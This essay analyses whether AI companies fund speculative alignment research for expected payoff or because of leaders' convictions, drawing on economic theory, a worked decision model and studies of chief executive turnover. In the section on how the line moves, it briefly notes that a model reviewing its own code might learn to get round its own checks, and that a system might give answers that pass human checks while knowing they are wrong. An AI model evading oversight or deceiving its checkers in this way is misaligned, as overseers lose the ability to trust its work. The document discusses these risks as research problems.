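# Why AI companies fund speculative alignment research: leaders' convictions or expected payoff

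## What speculative alignment research is and who pays for it

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it takes place inside frontier companies, which train some of the most capable AI models of their time. Some of the work has an obvious commercial use, because customers want a chatbot that does what they ask. Speculative alignment research addresses problems that researchers expect in future, more capable models, and it has no clear use in today's products.

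Some AI companies pay for speculative alignment research. One explanation is that it is a sound investment that any competent management would make. The other is that companies fund it only while their leaders and staff believe in the work.

### Work for today's products and work for future models

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in text from the internet, but a model that predicts text well may still fail to follow a request or make up an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tackled this in GPT-3, its large language model at the time. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted GPT-3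 by trial and error so that its answers scored higher with the second model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

This work produced useful results quickly. Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks their customers cared about, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a bigger model. A manager could approve a project like that for its near-term benefits, without holding any views about the distant future.

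But human feedback works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected that even experienced specialists would soon be unable to do so reliably. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot check. For years, work on this problem was about as far from a product as alignment research gets. One proposal was debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Early experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read.

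Google DeepMind's researchers worry about the same problem at higher stakes, where a system might give confident answers that pass human checks even though it, in some sense, knows they are wrong. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) accept that work on protections has to start before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would make them necessary. They call this an "evidence dilemma". Their approach is still less speculative than it could be, because they set aside the most remote dangers, including new risks from superintelligence, and favour measures that fit the way companies already train models.

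### How the line moves

Human feedback was once remote from business. Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers first developed it on simple simulated robots and Atari games. Scalable oversight has since begun to move closer to business use too. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 as a critic that reads a question and the code a model wrote in reply, then lists the errors. Contractors hid bugs in the code to create hard training cases and rated the resulting critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time, and the critic caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. It also reported some bugs that did not exist.

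About a year and a half later, OpenAI had deployed an automatic code reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say the critic research shaped their methods but was not ready to deploy as it stood. By October 2025 their reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. "This work is not about preparing for a distant future," they wrote. The team let the reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many.

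*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's code reviewer is compatible with that if it counts as a useful offshoot of oversight research rather than a solution to the underlying problem. The same model writes and reviews the code, and Trębacz and colleagues have no clean way to measure whether it learns to get round its own checks. They rely on indirect signs, which so far look reassuring, and this part of the work is still largely about future models.

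The code reviewer is also weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI may have paid for the early research without expecting a product from it. To explain a funding decision, we need to know what the people who made it expected to gain at the time, and a later product is a poor guide to that.

### What a company provides

Inside a company, funding consists of salaries, computing power, access to unreleased models and permission to publish. The critic project needed all of these. McAleese and colleagues had staff and experienced contractors, a GPT-4 model they could retrain, data from the system that trained ChatGPT, and permission to publish the results. Limited computing power still restricted how much of the ChatGPT data they could use.

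A company can cut any one of the four while keeping the others. Researchers may keep their salaries but lose their chips to product teams. They may have plenty of computing power but only last year's models to study, which is a serious loss if a problem shows up first in the newest ones. The company may also let the work continue in full but refuse to publish it, perhaps to keep a discovery from rivals or to avoid embarrassment. A company can still allow publication after a research leader leaves. The critic paper, from OpenAI's Superalignment team, came out after Jan Leike, one of its senior authors, had left the company.

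Headcount alone is therefore a poor measure of support, and so is an organisation chart. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. A merger like that could bring safety researchers closer to the newest models or give them the lowest priority for chips, and the new reporting lines are consistent with either outcome.

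Governments also fund this research. The acknowledgements of *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) list the US National Science Foundation and the alignment project of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Public grants can pay for salaries and computing, but they do not by themselves give researchers access to a company's unreleased models. If a frontier company stopped funding alignment research, only some of its work could continue elsewhere.

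### Payoff and conviction

According to the investment explanation, companies fund this research for its expected payoff, which is the gain a company could capture from the research, weighted by its probability and discounted for delay. Suppose a hypothetical research programme has a one in twenty chance of earning the company $1 billion in ten years, and otherwise earns nothing. At a discount rate of 10% a year, its expected payoff today is about $19 million, so it is worth funding if it costs less than that.

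This bet makes some sense, because a company that plans to sell systems more capable than its own engineers will need a way to check the systems' work, and it cannot develop one just before launch. Whatever it discovers, a research programme also brings side returns: easier hiring, a better reputation and smoother dealings with regulators. It is harder to tell how much of the gain a company can keep from its rivals, a question that economic theory covers at length.

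People who favour the conviction explanation think speculative alignment research survives because someone with authority wants it to. They doubt that an ordinary manager would fund it for its expected returns, since the gains are distant, rivals can read whatever the company publishes, and product teams want the same chips this quarter.

But "conviction" can mean two things. One is a leader's belief that very capable and possibly dangerous AI is near, which raises the payoff that leader expects. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in 2023 spent absorbing the thought that there would be machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. If a leader in the invented case thinks the programme has a one in four chance of earning the $1 billion, and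 in two years instead of ten, the expected payoff rises to about $207 million, more than ten times the earlier figure, and that leader may still care only about profit.

Conviction as value is a leader's willingness to give up profit to reduce danger to others. It is harder to observe, since anyone can claim to have it. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz (2026) takes Pachocki to mean that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling (training models with ever more computing power) if it needs to. That would be a real sacrifice for a company that sells access to its models, but it is only a commentator's paraphrase of a statement about the future. A leader who thought that an uncontrolled model would ruin the company might also hold back for selfish reasons.

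### What it would mean to explain the funding

Saying that leaders' convictions or expected payoff explains the funding is a claim about what would happen without that factor. The claim depends on whether the research would continue under leaders who lacked those convictions, and whether it would continue under the same leaders if it brought no return, including side benefits.

| Continues under leaders without the conviction? | Continues under the same leaders with no return? | Most natural reading |
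|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Expected payoff explains the funding |
| No | Yes | Conviction as value explains it |
| No | No | Conviction as belief explains it: these leaders expect a return that others do not |
| Yes | Yes | Either payoff or value would be enough alone |

When a company's research stops after its leaders leave, outsiders may mistake a project pursued for profit for an idealistic one. The research can also stop this way when leaders had mixed motives, for instance if they were willing to bear part of its cost but not all of it.

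Nobody can run these experiments. The closest thing to a test of the leaders' role is what happens when people who can decide how much money, staff and computing power the research gets leave or are replaced. This test is imperfect because successors often share their predecessors' views. Finding out whether leaders would continue without a return means looking for times when the research requires the company to give up something it wants. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point about Anthropic's public commitments to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, saying that the real test comes when the public benefit gets expensive.

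### The companies, and why the answer matters

Five companies matter most to the question:

- Anthropic makes the Claude models; seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.
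- Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, which has large businesses outside AI.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models under its founder, Mark Zuckerberg.
- SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, works on both rockets and AI, as NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* noted, and it includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models.

Whether leaders' convictions or expected payoff explains the funding affects what is likely to happen to it when a company sells shares to the public or loses its founders. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If it funds speculative research for the expected payoff, the new shareholders don't threaten that research, since well-informed investors would want it to continue.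 If it funds the research because of its founders' values, the funding depends on the founders keeping control. Investors may already consider this when valuing the company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to the public could lead some of them to discount the stock.

For now, Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of financially disinterested trustees, can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, and he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic, by contrast, puts AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, ahead of national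 security, public policy and social enterprise. If the research relies on conviction, its future after the founders leave would depend largely on which description is right.

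## What economic theory predicts about research with no product

Since the 1950s economists have asked why a company that answers to its owners would pay for research whose results anyone can use. They mostly meant basic research, which aims to understand a subject with no particular application in view. Speculative alignment research differs slightly because its researchers have an application in view, but the models it applies to do not exist yet. The two look much the same in a company's budget, because the cost comes now and the gains are late, uncertain and hard to keep from rivals.

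### Why companies spend too little

Economists still build on two early papers, Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and a more general treatment that Kenneth Arrow published three years later. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that he and Arrow had both seen research largely in terms of market failure, the idea that markets left to themselves sometimes supply less of a good than society would want.

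In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) predicted that a market economy would invest too little in research because research is risky, its results are hard to own, and the information it produces can serve any number of users.

Because of risk, a company may turn down a project that is worth doing on average if it cannot afford the likely failure. Insurance would not help much, since an inventor insured against failure has less reason to work for success. Arrow thought the best a private economy could do was to let large corporations run many projects, each small relative to the company's revenue, so that the successes pay for the failures.

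The deeper problem is that information is hard to own. The first buyer can copy it at almost no cost and compete with the seller. Buyers also cannot tell what information is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it they have no reason to pay. Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a metal resists high heat. The discoverer could perhaps charge manufacturers who use the metal, but no workable patent law could charge another inventor who hears of the discovery and starts testing related metals because of it. Using an idea in production also reveals at least some of it, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them.

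Arrow argues that basic research is the least likely to earn a company money because its results are used in further research, where it is hardest to charge for them. It is likely to be profitable only if the company can stop others from using the results, and that secrecy slows everyone's research.

The same argument applies to AI. A method for checking the work of models that outperform their checkers would be useful to every frontier company. The company that discovered it could publish it, which would give it to competitors, or keep it secret and risk departing researchers taking it with them. Researchers do leave to start or join competitors, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

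Arrow's metal is an imperfect comparison. Much of the benefit of preventing an AI disaster would go to people who never use the research or buy anything from the company, and the company can't charge them for it. This makes the underinvestment worse. On the other hand, a company that fears such a disaster gains something when rivals copy its safety methods, because a rival's uncontrolled model could harm it too.

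In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) fitted a model of the economy to data on French companies from 2000 to 2006. They estimated that companies ignore 68% of the benefit that their basic research brings to other industries. They also found that total research spending was not far below the ideal, but that too much went to applied research and too little to basic research. The 68% depends on the model's assumptions, and French firms of twenty years ago differ greatly from frontier AI companies. Still, a similar imbalance would not be surprising among AI companies, with plenty of money for human feedback and code review, which improve products, and less for the problems of models that nobody has built.

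Underinvestment means spending less than would be best for society. If the benefit to society is enormous, a profit-seeking company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars and still underinvest, so a large budget is compatible with ordinary self-interest.

### Why some companies pay anyway

Rosenberg (1990), in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, took up the puzzle that Nelson and Arrow had left. According to a summary on AcaWiki, a site that summarizes academic papers, his main answer was that established companies that can plan far ahead may treat basic research as a very long-term investment. People also made some discoveries by accident while working on something practical, and a few of these won Nobel prizes. Researchers may have their own reasons for doing fundamental work, whatever their employer wants. Companies may need to take part in a research community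 to keep up with it. In some unusual markets, such as those where the government is the only buyer, research can be a sign of competence.

Most of these reasons could apply to alignment. A team fixing a product may discover by accident a general way that models mislead their users. An engineer whose job is to improve this year's chatbot may spend some time on the problems of later ones, in which case the research happens even if no leader believes in it. A bank or ministry choosing a model cannot easily inspect how it will behave, and a serious research group is some evidence that the seller understands its product.

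Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) cites research showing that companies that do their own research and development (R&D) are better able to use information from elsewhere. This weakens Arrow's argument somewhat, because a company can use a rival's discovery for free only if its staff can understand it. A company that wanted to copy Google DeepMind's alignment methods would need some alignment researchers of its own. This gives companies a good reason to have a competent alignment team, but little reason to have the best one in the world.

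*Reaching beyond low-hanging fruit* (Ceccagnoli, Lee and Walsh, 2023) offers some evidence for this from a survey of more than 5,100 US manufacturing firms. Among firms that brought out products based on other people's inventions, those that did basic research tended to choose more innovative inventions. The data cannot show that the research caused the difference.

Nelson's answer in 1959 was that a company that makes many things has a better chance of finding a use for an unexpected discovery. His example was the chemicals company Du Pont, where Wallace Carothers began exploring a new field of chemistry with no practical aim. Du Pont expected almost any breakthrough in that field to be worth something to it, and the work eventually led to nylon. Akcigit and colleagues found that French companies active in more industries spent a larger share of their research money on basic research. Earlier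 tests of Nelson's idea gave mixed results. Ceccagnoli and colleagues suggest that this may be because many companies buy inventions from others. When they looked only at products that companies had invented themselves, basic research was associated with more innovative products in companies that operated in several industries, but not in other companies.

If the incentive to fund open-ended research depends on breadth, Google has a stronger commercial reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to fund such research on AI, since it has more businesses that could use the results. I doubt this applies as strongly to alignment research, because a way to supervise very capable models is useful only to a company that builds or uses such models, whatever else it sells. A company that makes only AI may also have another kind of breadth, because it may sell that AI to dozens of industries.

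Commercial reasons for research can also disappear. At its peak in the late 1960s, Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with PhDs. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) describes how large American companies later moved away from research and towards development. Research fell from 28% of corporate R&D spending in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. Universities and start-ups were supplying more inventions that a big company could license or buy, and in-house research became less valuable to the companies. In another paper, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi concluded that large firms still seem to value the patents that come from science, but no longer the scientific capability behind them.

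Companies can therefore close a laboratory even if their executives still believe in the value of science. A frontier company could likewise leave alignment research to universities and non-profits and adopt whatever worked. That would be difficult now because outsiders often lack access to unreleased models. If outsiders got that access, as many safety researchers would like, companies would have less commercial reason to do the research themselves.

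### Three accounts of corporate good deeds

The theory of basic research mostly assumes that companies want money. Other economists have asked why companies do good. In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Bénabou and Tirole (2010) distinguish three meanings of corporate social responsibility: taking a longer view of profit, doing good on behalf of stakeholders, and philanthropy initiated by insiders.

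According to the long-run profit account, good behaviour eventually raises profits, and managers who think only about the next quarter miss the opportunity. In the simplest form of the investment explanation, companies fund alignment research for this long-run profit, and any benefit to the rest of the world is a by-product.

In the stakeholder account, customers, investors or employees care about a cause and will give something up for it, such as a higher salary elsewhere. The company does the good deed on their behalf and may earn as much as it would have otherwise. An alignment researcher, for example, might accept lower pay to work on the problem, and economists have tested for this among scientists by looking at the wages they accept. In this case the staff hold the conviction, and their managers can be indifferent to the cause and still fund the research because it saves on wages. In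 the terms used for AI companies, this saving is a side return.

Insider philanthropy is closest to conviction as value. Executives or directors spend the company's money on causes they favour, and shareholders bear at least part of the cost. The insiders' own loss depends on their share of the profits. Founders can hold most of the votes with a much smaller part of the shares, so a large loss for the company may be a modest one for them.

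Real companies may fit more than one account. A writer on an online AI safety forum argues that a company's safety spending is an investment in problems that will come up later and, more cynically, a worthwhile political move that attracts talent and makes the company look responsible to regulators and intellectuals. More broadly, the writer argues that responding to incentives does not make a company short-sighted, citing Amazon and Facebook, which respond strongly to incentives but whose leaders have often done things that looked wasteful at the time because they expected them to pay off years later. I think self-interest could support this kind of long-term spending. A company's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of its motives, since managers who wanted only the recruits and the goodwill would still talk about the long term.

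A frontier AI company that funds alignment research may be reducing harm that its own products might do, which is not true of most corporate philanthropy, such as a gift to an opera house. If courts or regulators made AI companies pay for the damage their models cause, some of the research's benefit to others would also save the company money, and even selfish managers would want more of the research.

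### A simple model of the decision

An illustrative model can put these motives on one scale. Suppose that a company funds a research programme if

**q·p·V + R + w·q·p·S ≥ C**

where

- q is the chance that the company will soon build models that need the research;
- p is the chance that the research succeeds;
- V is the private gain if it does, in today's money;
- R is the side returns, such as easier hiring, which arrive whether or not the research succeeds;
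- S is the benefit to everyone else if it succeeds;
- w is the weight that leaders give to a dollar of benefit to others, compared with a dollar for the company;
- C is the cost.

Payoff is the first two terms. Conviction as belief raises q, and often V and p as well. Conviction as value is w.

Suppose a research programme costs $200 million. The company's leaders think there is an even chance that they will soon need it (q = 0.5) and a one in twenty chance that it will work (p = 0.05). Success would be worth $2 billion to the company, so the expected gain from the research itself is 0.5 × 0.05 × $2 billion, or $50 million. Side returns add $60 million. If the leaders give no weight to benefits for anyone outside the company, they refuse the project because the total of $110 million is less than the cost.

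A second leader is just as selfish but thinks that very capable models are close (q = 0.9) and that controlling them would be worth $5 billion. The expected gain is then $225 million, or $285 million with the side returns, so this leader approves the project.

Alternatively, with the first set of figures, if success would be worth $1 trillion to the rest of the world, the expected benefit to others is 0.5 × 0.05 × $1 trillion, or $25 billion. The leaders' expected payoff is $90 million short of the cost, so funding the research is worthwhile to them if they give the benefit to others a weight of at least 0.0036 ($90 million divided by $25 billion).

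| Leaders | q | V | w | Total they count | Decision at a cost of $200m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views, no altruism | 0.5 | $2bn | 0 | $110m | Refuse |
| Expect the need sooner | 0.9 | $2bn | 0 | $150m | Refuse |
| Expect a larger gain | 0.5 | $5bn | 0 | $185m | Refuse |
| Expect both | 0.9 | $5bn | 0 | $285m | Fund |
| Ordinary views, slight altruism | 0.5 | $2bn | 0.0036 | $200m | Fund, just |

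The leader who expects both would sincerely describe the programme as sound business, though most other managers would turn it down. Outsiders, and even the leader, may see only a company following its commercial interest. In a sense it is, but the decision depends on a belief about the future that a successor may not share.

A weight of 0.0036 is also very small. Someone with that weight would give up a dollar of the company's money only if other people gained about $278. Funding research that looks unprofitable is therefore weak evidence of great altruism. We can infer at most that the company's leaders care a little about others, or that they believe the stakes are high.

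This conclusion depends on S, the benefit to others. If S were $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, the weight would have to be ten times larger. S should count only the benefit that the company's own work adds, which is much smaller if a rival would have made the same discovery a few months later. Two companies that both care about the outcome might then each leave the work to the other.

The effects of belief and value also multiply each other. A leader who sees no chance of needing the research has no reason to fund it beyond the side returns, however large w is. Someone who sincerely wants to protect the public but thinks dangerous AI is a century away will spend the money on something else. If q is 0.9 and the other figures keep their original values, a weight of about 0.0011 is enough to justify the funding, less than a third of what the leaders with ordinary views would need.

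The precise probabilities are the least realistic part of this example. Nelson came to think that he and Arrow had been too ready to treat the uncertainty of research as a set of known odds. He wrote that the people involved had often not imagined the path that events took. If p were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the leaders with ordinary views and no altruism would count an expected payoff of $210 million and approve the programme. I don't see what evidence a manager could use today to choose between those two numbers for, say, research on supervising superhuman models. Competent managements could reasonably disagree, so the investment explanation does not predict one decision for all of them.

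### When products need the same chips

The cost of research includes the value of whatever else the company could have done with the resources. For alignment research, those resources are largely computing power. Suppose half of the $200 million is what product teams could earn with the chips. If demand for the company's products grows and the chips could now earn twice as much, the true cost of the programme rises to $300 million, even if the company pays its suppliers no more than before.

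At that cost, even the leader who counted on $285 million gives up the programme. The slightly altruistic leaders give it up too, because they would now need a weight of 0.0076, about double what they have. None of them has changed their mind about AI or about other people, but an observer who saw only the cut might well conclude that the company had stopped caring.

By the same arithmetic, keeping a programme's budget steady while chips are short is a larger sacrifice than starting the programme when they were plentiful, so it is better evidence of conviction.

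Competition can change the gains as well as the cost. Arrow compared a monopolist with an inventor who licenses a cost-saving invention to a competitive industry. If the invention is big enough, the inventor can collect P′, the whole monopoly profit at the new, lower cost. The monopolist was already earning P, so it gains only P′ − P. On this reasoning, which sets aside leaks, competition makes invention more attractive.

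I think the effect reverses for research that prevents disasters. A company that already earns P would lose it if one of its models caused a catastrophe, so the most profitable company has the most to protect. Stronger competition lowers that profit and also makes the chips more valuable to product teams. Competition could still help safety research if customers chose between companies based on how well their models behave, but then the research would be close to a product and no longer very speculative.

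### Where the explanations disagree

A change of leader is an imperfect test for another reason besides successors sharing their predecessors' views. In the forum discussion about incentives, the same author suggests that nearly all very successful large companies need a leader with vision who will take long-term action that nothing inside the company rewards, and that everything else drifts back towards local incentives. If so, even a profitable research programme could lapse when that leader leaves. Studies of chief executives in other industries have tried to measure how much individual leaders matter in this way.

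Losing the side returns would also be informative, though it would not neatly separate leaders' values from the expected payoff. If recruits and regulators stopped caring about alignment research, R would fall to zero in the worked example. The leader with strong beliefs would still expect $225 million and continue. The slightly altruistic leaders would expect only $140 million and stop, unless their weight on others was at least 0.006. A small amount of altruism may therefore be enough to sustain a programme only while the research also helps recruitment.

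The problems a company chooses and what it publishes may be better evidence of its motives than the size of the budget, because the three motives lead to different kinds of work. Managers who want a reputation will favour research that outsiders can see and admire. Those who expect to need the results will fund work on whatever could block the company's next model, and may prefer to keep them secret. Leaders who care about other people have a reason to share useful safety methods with competitors, and to fund studies that might show the company's own product should not be sold. But an altruistic leader might keep a finding secret because it would help people misuse AI, and a selfish one might share a safety method to avoid an accident that would lead to regulation of the whole industry.

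| What happens | If payoff explains the funding | If belief explains it | If value explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new leader takes over | Little change, provided the successor also plans for the long term | Falls if the successor expects powerful AI later or sees less money in controlling it | Falls if the successor cares less about others, unless the company's rules prevent it |
| Side returns vanish | Falls sharply, except for work close to a product | Continues if the expected gain covers the cost by itself | Continues only if leaders will bear the extra cost |
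| Competition sharpens | Falls as chips become more valuable to product teams, unless customers reward safety | Falls too, but may recover if leaders think the race brings powerful models sooner | Falls less, and may rise if leaders think the race is dangerous |
| Publication | Papers that attract staff and reassure regulators; silence about embarrassing results and useful secrets | Enough to stay in touch with outside researchers; the most valuable methods stay in-house | Safety methods that rivals can use, and findings that embarrass the company; secrecy where publication would help misuse |
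| Choice of projects | Visible work, or work that could soon improve a product | Problems that could block the company's own future models | Problems that matter to everyone, including some whose solution would cost the company sales |

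## How much a change of chief executive alters spending in other industries

If a leader's convictions sustain unprofitable spending, that spending should change when a new leader takes over. AI companies have changed leaders too rarely to show how often this happens. Companies in other industries often replace their chief executives, and economists have used those changes to estimate how much a company's spending depends on who runs it. The spending most like speculative alignment research is on R&D and corporate social responsibility, because both cost money now and may bring no quick return.

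### Following managers from one company to another

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, studied the influence of individual executives by following those who changed employers. Comparing companies with different leaders would not isolate that influence, because a drug company spends more on research than a supermarket whoever is in charge. In records of large US companies from 1969 to 1999, they found slightly over 500 top executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms, giving a sample of about 600 firms.

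Bertrand and Schoar used a method called fixed effects. Suppose one company normally spends 4% of its sales on research and another spends 8%. A manager joins the first company, where spending rises to 5%, and later moves to the second, where it rises to 9%. The gap between 4% and 8% is the difference between the two companies' fixed effects. The extra percentage point at both companies under the manager is the manager's fixed effect. Bertrand and Schoar also allowed for the year and for each company's size and finances.

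They then measured how much of the variation in each decision they could explain without knowing who the managers were, and how much more they could explain once they knew. They used adjusted R², which corrects for the improvement that comes automatically from adding variables.

| Decision | Firm, year and finances only | With chief executives added | With finance chiefs and other top executives added too |
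|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Capital investment | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Dividends | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Overheads | 46% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing who the chief executive was explained an additional one percentage point of the variation in R&D spending, compared with 37 points for overheads. Most of the improvement for R&D came from knowing who the other executives were, many of whom ran divisions. An AI company's head of research may therefore matter as much to a research budget as its chief executive.

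Managers' influence on R&D spending was modest, but it seemed to persist when they changed companies. For every dollar of R&D spending above the expected level at a manager's first company, spending at the second tended to be about 65 cents higher than expected. In the three years before the manager arrived, the corresponding figure was only 9 cents.

The main weakness of the method is that companies choose whom to hire. A board that has decided to do more research may look for an executive with a record of it, and the method then attributes the effect of the board's decision to the executive. Bertrand and Schoar accept that executives do not end up at firms by chance, and do not claim to have estimated managers' causal effect. The method may also have a more basic flaw. Other researchers repeated the analysis after randomly assigning managers to firms where those managers had never worked,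 and the apparent effects were generally as strong as with the real data.

A bigger problem for AI is that a founder who never leaves can't be compared across two companies. If research spending has been high for as long as the founder has been in charge, the method counts it as a permanent feature of the firm. The 78% in the table can therefore include the influence of long-serving leaders as well as circumstances.

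### Departures that nobody planned

One way round the hiring problem is to study leaders who leave for reasons unconnected with the business. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce compared these departures with the rest in *Managers with and without Style* (2013). An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 US firms from 1990 to 2007 and looked at departures due to death, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirement. It found no significant abnormal change in the firms' growth, investment, borrowing or profitability afterwards.

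In the published version of their paper, Fee and colleagues found that company policies changed no more than usual after chief executives left for reasons unrelated to the business. After other departures the changes were abnormally large, and larger still when the company probably had more candidates to choose from. They take this as a sign that managers do have styles, and that boards know a manager's style when they hire. If so, a new leader changes a company's policies mainly when the board wants them changed.

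*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on R&D. It studies 449 deaths in office of chief executives of listed US companies between 1980 and 2012. It compares changes at each firm, from the last financial year before the death to two years after it, with changes at firms of similar size in the same industry.

Average R&D spending hardly changed after a chief executive died suddenly. Jenter and colleagues also measured how widely changes in R&D varied between firms, because large increases at some could have offset large cuts at others. The spread was the same as at the comparison firms. Profit margins, however, moved by an extra 3.9 percentage points, up at some firms and down at others. When the chief executive had been ill before dying, R&D spending fell slightly, but the drop was only marginally statistically significant.

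Investors thought individual leaders mattered. Over the four trading days around the news of a chief executive's sudden death, a tenth of the companies lost at least 13% of their value relative to the market, and another tenth gained at least 11%. A chief executive seems able to make a large difference to a company's value while its research budget stays much the same.

Although the sample included 449 deaths, only 49 of the firms with sudden deaths had usable R&D figures, so a moderate effect could easily have been missed. The firms were also mostly small. Half of those in the full sample had assets of $92 million or less, which would not pay for a single large training run today.

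If a budget stays steady after a leader dies, that also does not prove the leader had no influence. The board may have looked for a successor with similar views, or the leader may have built a research department strong enough to protect its budget. These studies estimate the effect of replacing a leader with the successor the company chooses. That is the practical question for a frontier company, but it is narrower than whether the research would ever have begun without the leader.

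### Good works and whose money pays for them

Leaders' personal values can influence spending on corporate social responsibility more than spending on R&D, because R&D usually has a business case that most managers would accept, while the case for corporate social responsibility is often weaker.

Using fixed effects, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2019) found in *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility* that chief executives explain 59% of the variation in companies' social responsibility scores, and firms explain 23%. Companies with materialistic leaders, meaning they owned relatively many luxury assets, had lower scores. Davidson put philanthropy by the Fortune Global 500, the world's largest companies by revenue, at more than $15 billion a year.

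The 59% for social responsibility is not directly comparable with the single percentage point for R&D. Bertrand and Schoar counted only what chief executives explained beyond all the other factors, whereas Davidson and colleagues reported separate shares for leaders and firms. The 59% also depends somewhat on the details of the analysis, and was 63% in the 2016 draft of *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility*.

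The higher share does not establish causation either. Boards consider good works, among other things, when they choose a chief executive, and a leader's years in office coincide with other events that affect the company, such as a scandal or a boom. A score is also an imperfect guide to spending, since a company might improve its rating by adopting a policy that costs very little. Still, the direction of the contrast with R&D is what one would expect if leaders have more freedom where the commercial reasons are weaker.

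Even if leaders determine this spending, they may be doing it for the shareholders. *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (Cheng, Hong and Shue, 2023) tested this using the 2003 cut in US dividend taxes. The cut should have made good works more expensive for executives who owned shares, because money the company gave away could no longer reach them as a lightly taxed dividend.

If a company spends $1 million on a good cause instead of paying it out as dividends, an executive who owns 2% of the shares personally gives up $13,000 when the dividend tax is 35%, and $17,000 when it is cut to 15%. An executive with no shares gives up nothing in either case, so the tax cut should make no difference. An executive with half the shares was already giving up $325,000 at the higher rate, and so already had a strong reason to refuse wasteful spending. The largest reaction should therefore come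 from companies whose insiders own a moderate share.

Cheng and colleagues found that responsibility ratings fell more at companies with moderate insider ownership than at others, and that the market value of those companies rose relative to that of the others. In the working-paper version, they added a second test based on shareholder votes on proposals to tighten the supervision of managers. They compared proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed, since luck largely decides which side of 50% a close vote falls on. Ratings then grew more slowly at companies where the proposals passed.

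This evidence fits insider philanthropy best of the three accounts of corporate good deeds, at least for the last dollars spent. Such spending may not all waste shareholders' money, because a company could profit from its first $10 million of good works and lose money on the next $5 million. The ratings are again a stand-in for spending.

The tax test also has an advantage over studies of departures, because it uses a change in what generosity costs executives and doesn't require anyone to leave. Executives who were willing to do good at little cost to themselves did less of it when the cost rose. AI founders who sincerely care about safety might likewise spend less on it if it cost them more.

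### When many companies change course together

Many large American companies retreated from scientific research over decades, under a long succession of chief executives, so the departure of particular leaders can hardly explain the retreat.

Arora and colleagues found that companies' retreat from science was associated with globalisation and with companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. They did not find that science had become less useful for invention, or that companies were doing as much science as before but publishing less of it. If Nelson was right that a firm with many products has more chances to use an unexpected discovery, narrower companies would have less reason to pay for open-ended research.

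These are associations, and managers' opinions could still have played a part. If a generation of executives learned from one another, or from investors, that a company should stick to its main business, the resulting change would look much like a response to economic conditions. Replacing any one executive would have made little difference, because the successor would probably have believed the same thing, so a study that compares successive leaders cannot detect the effect of a belief they share.

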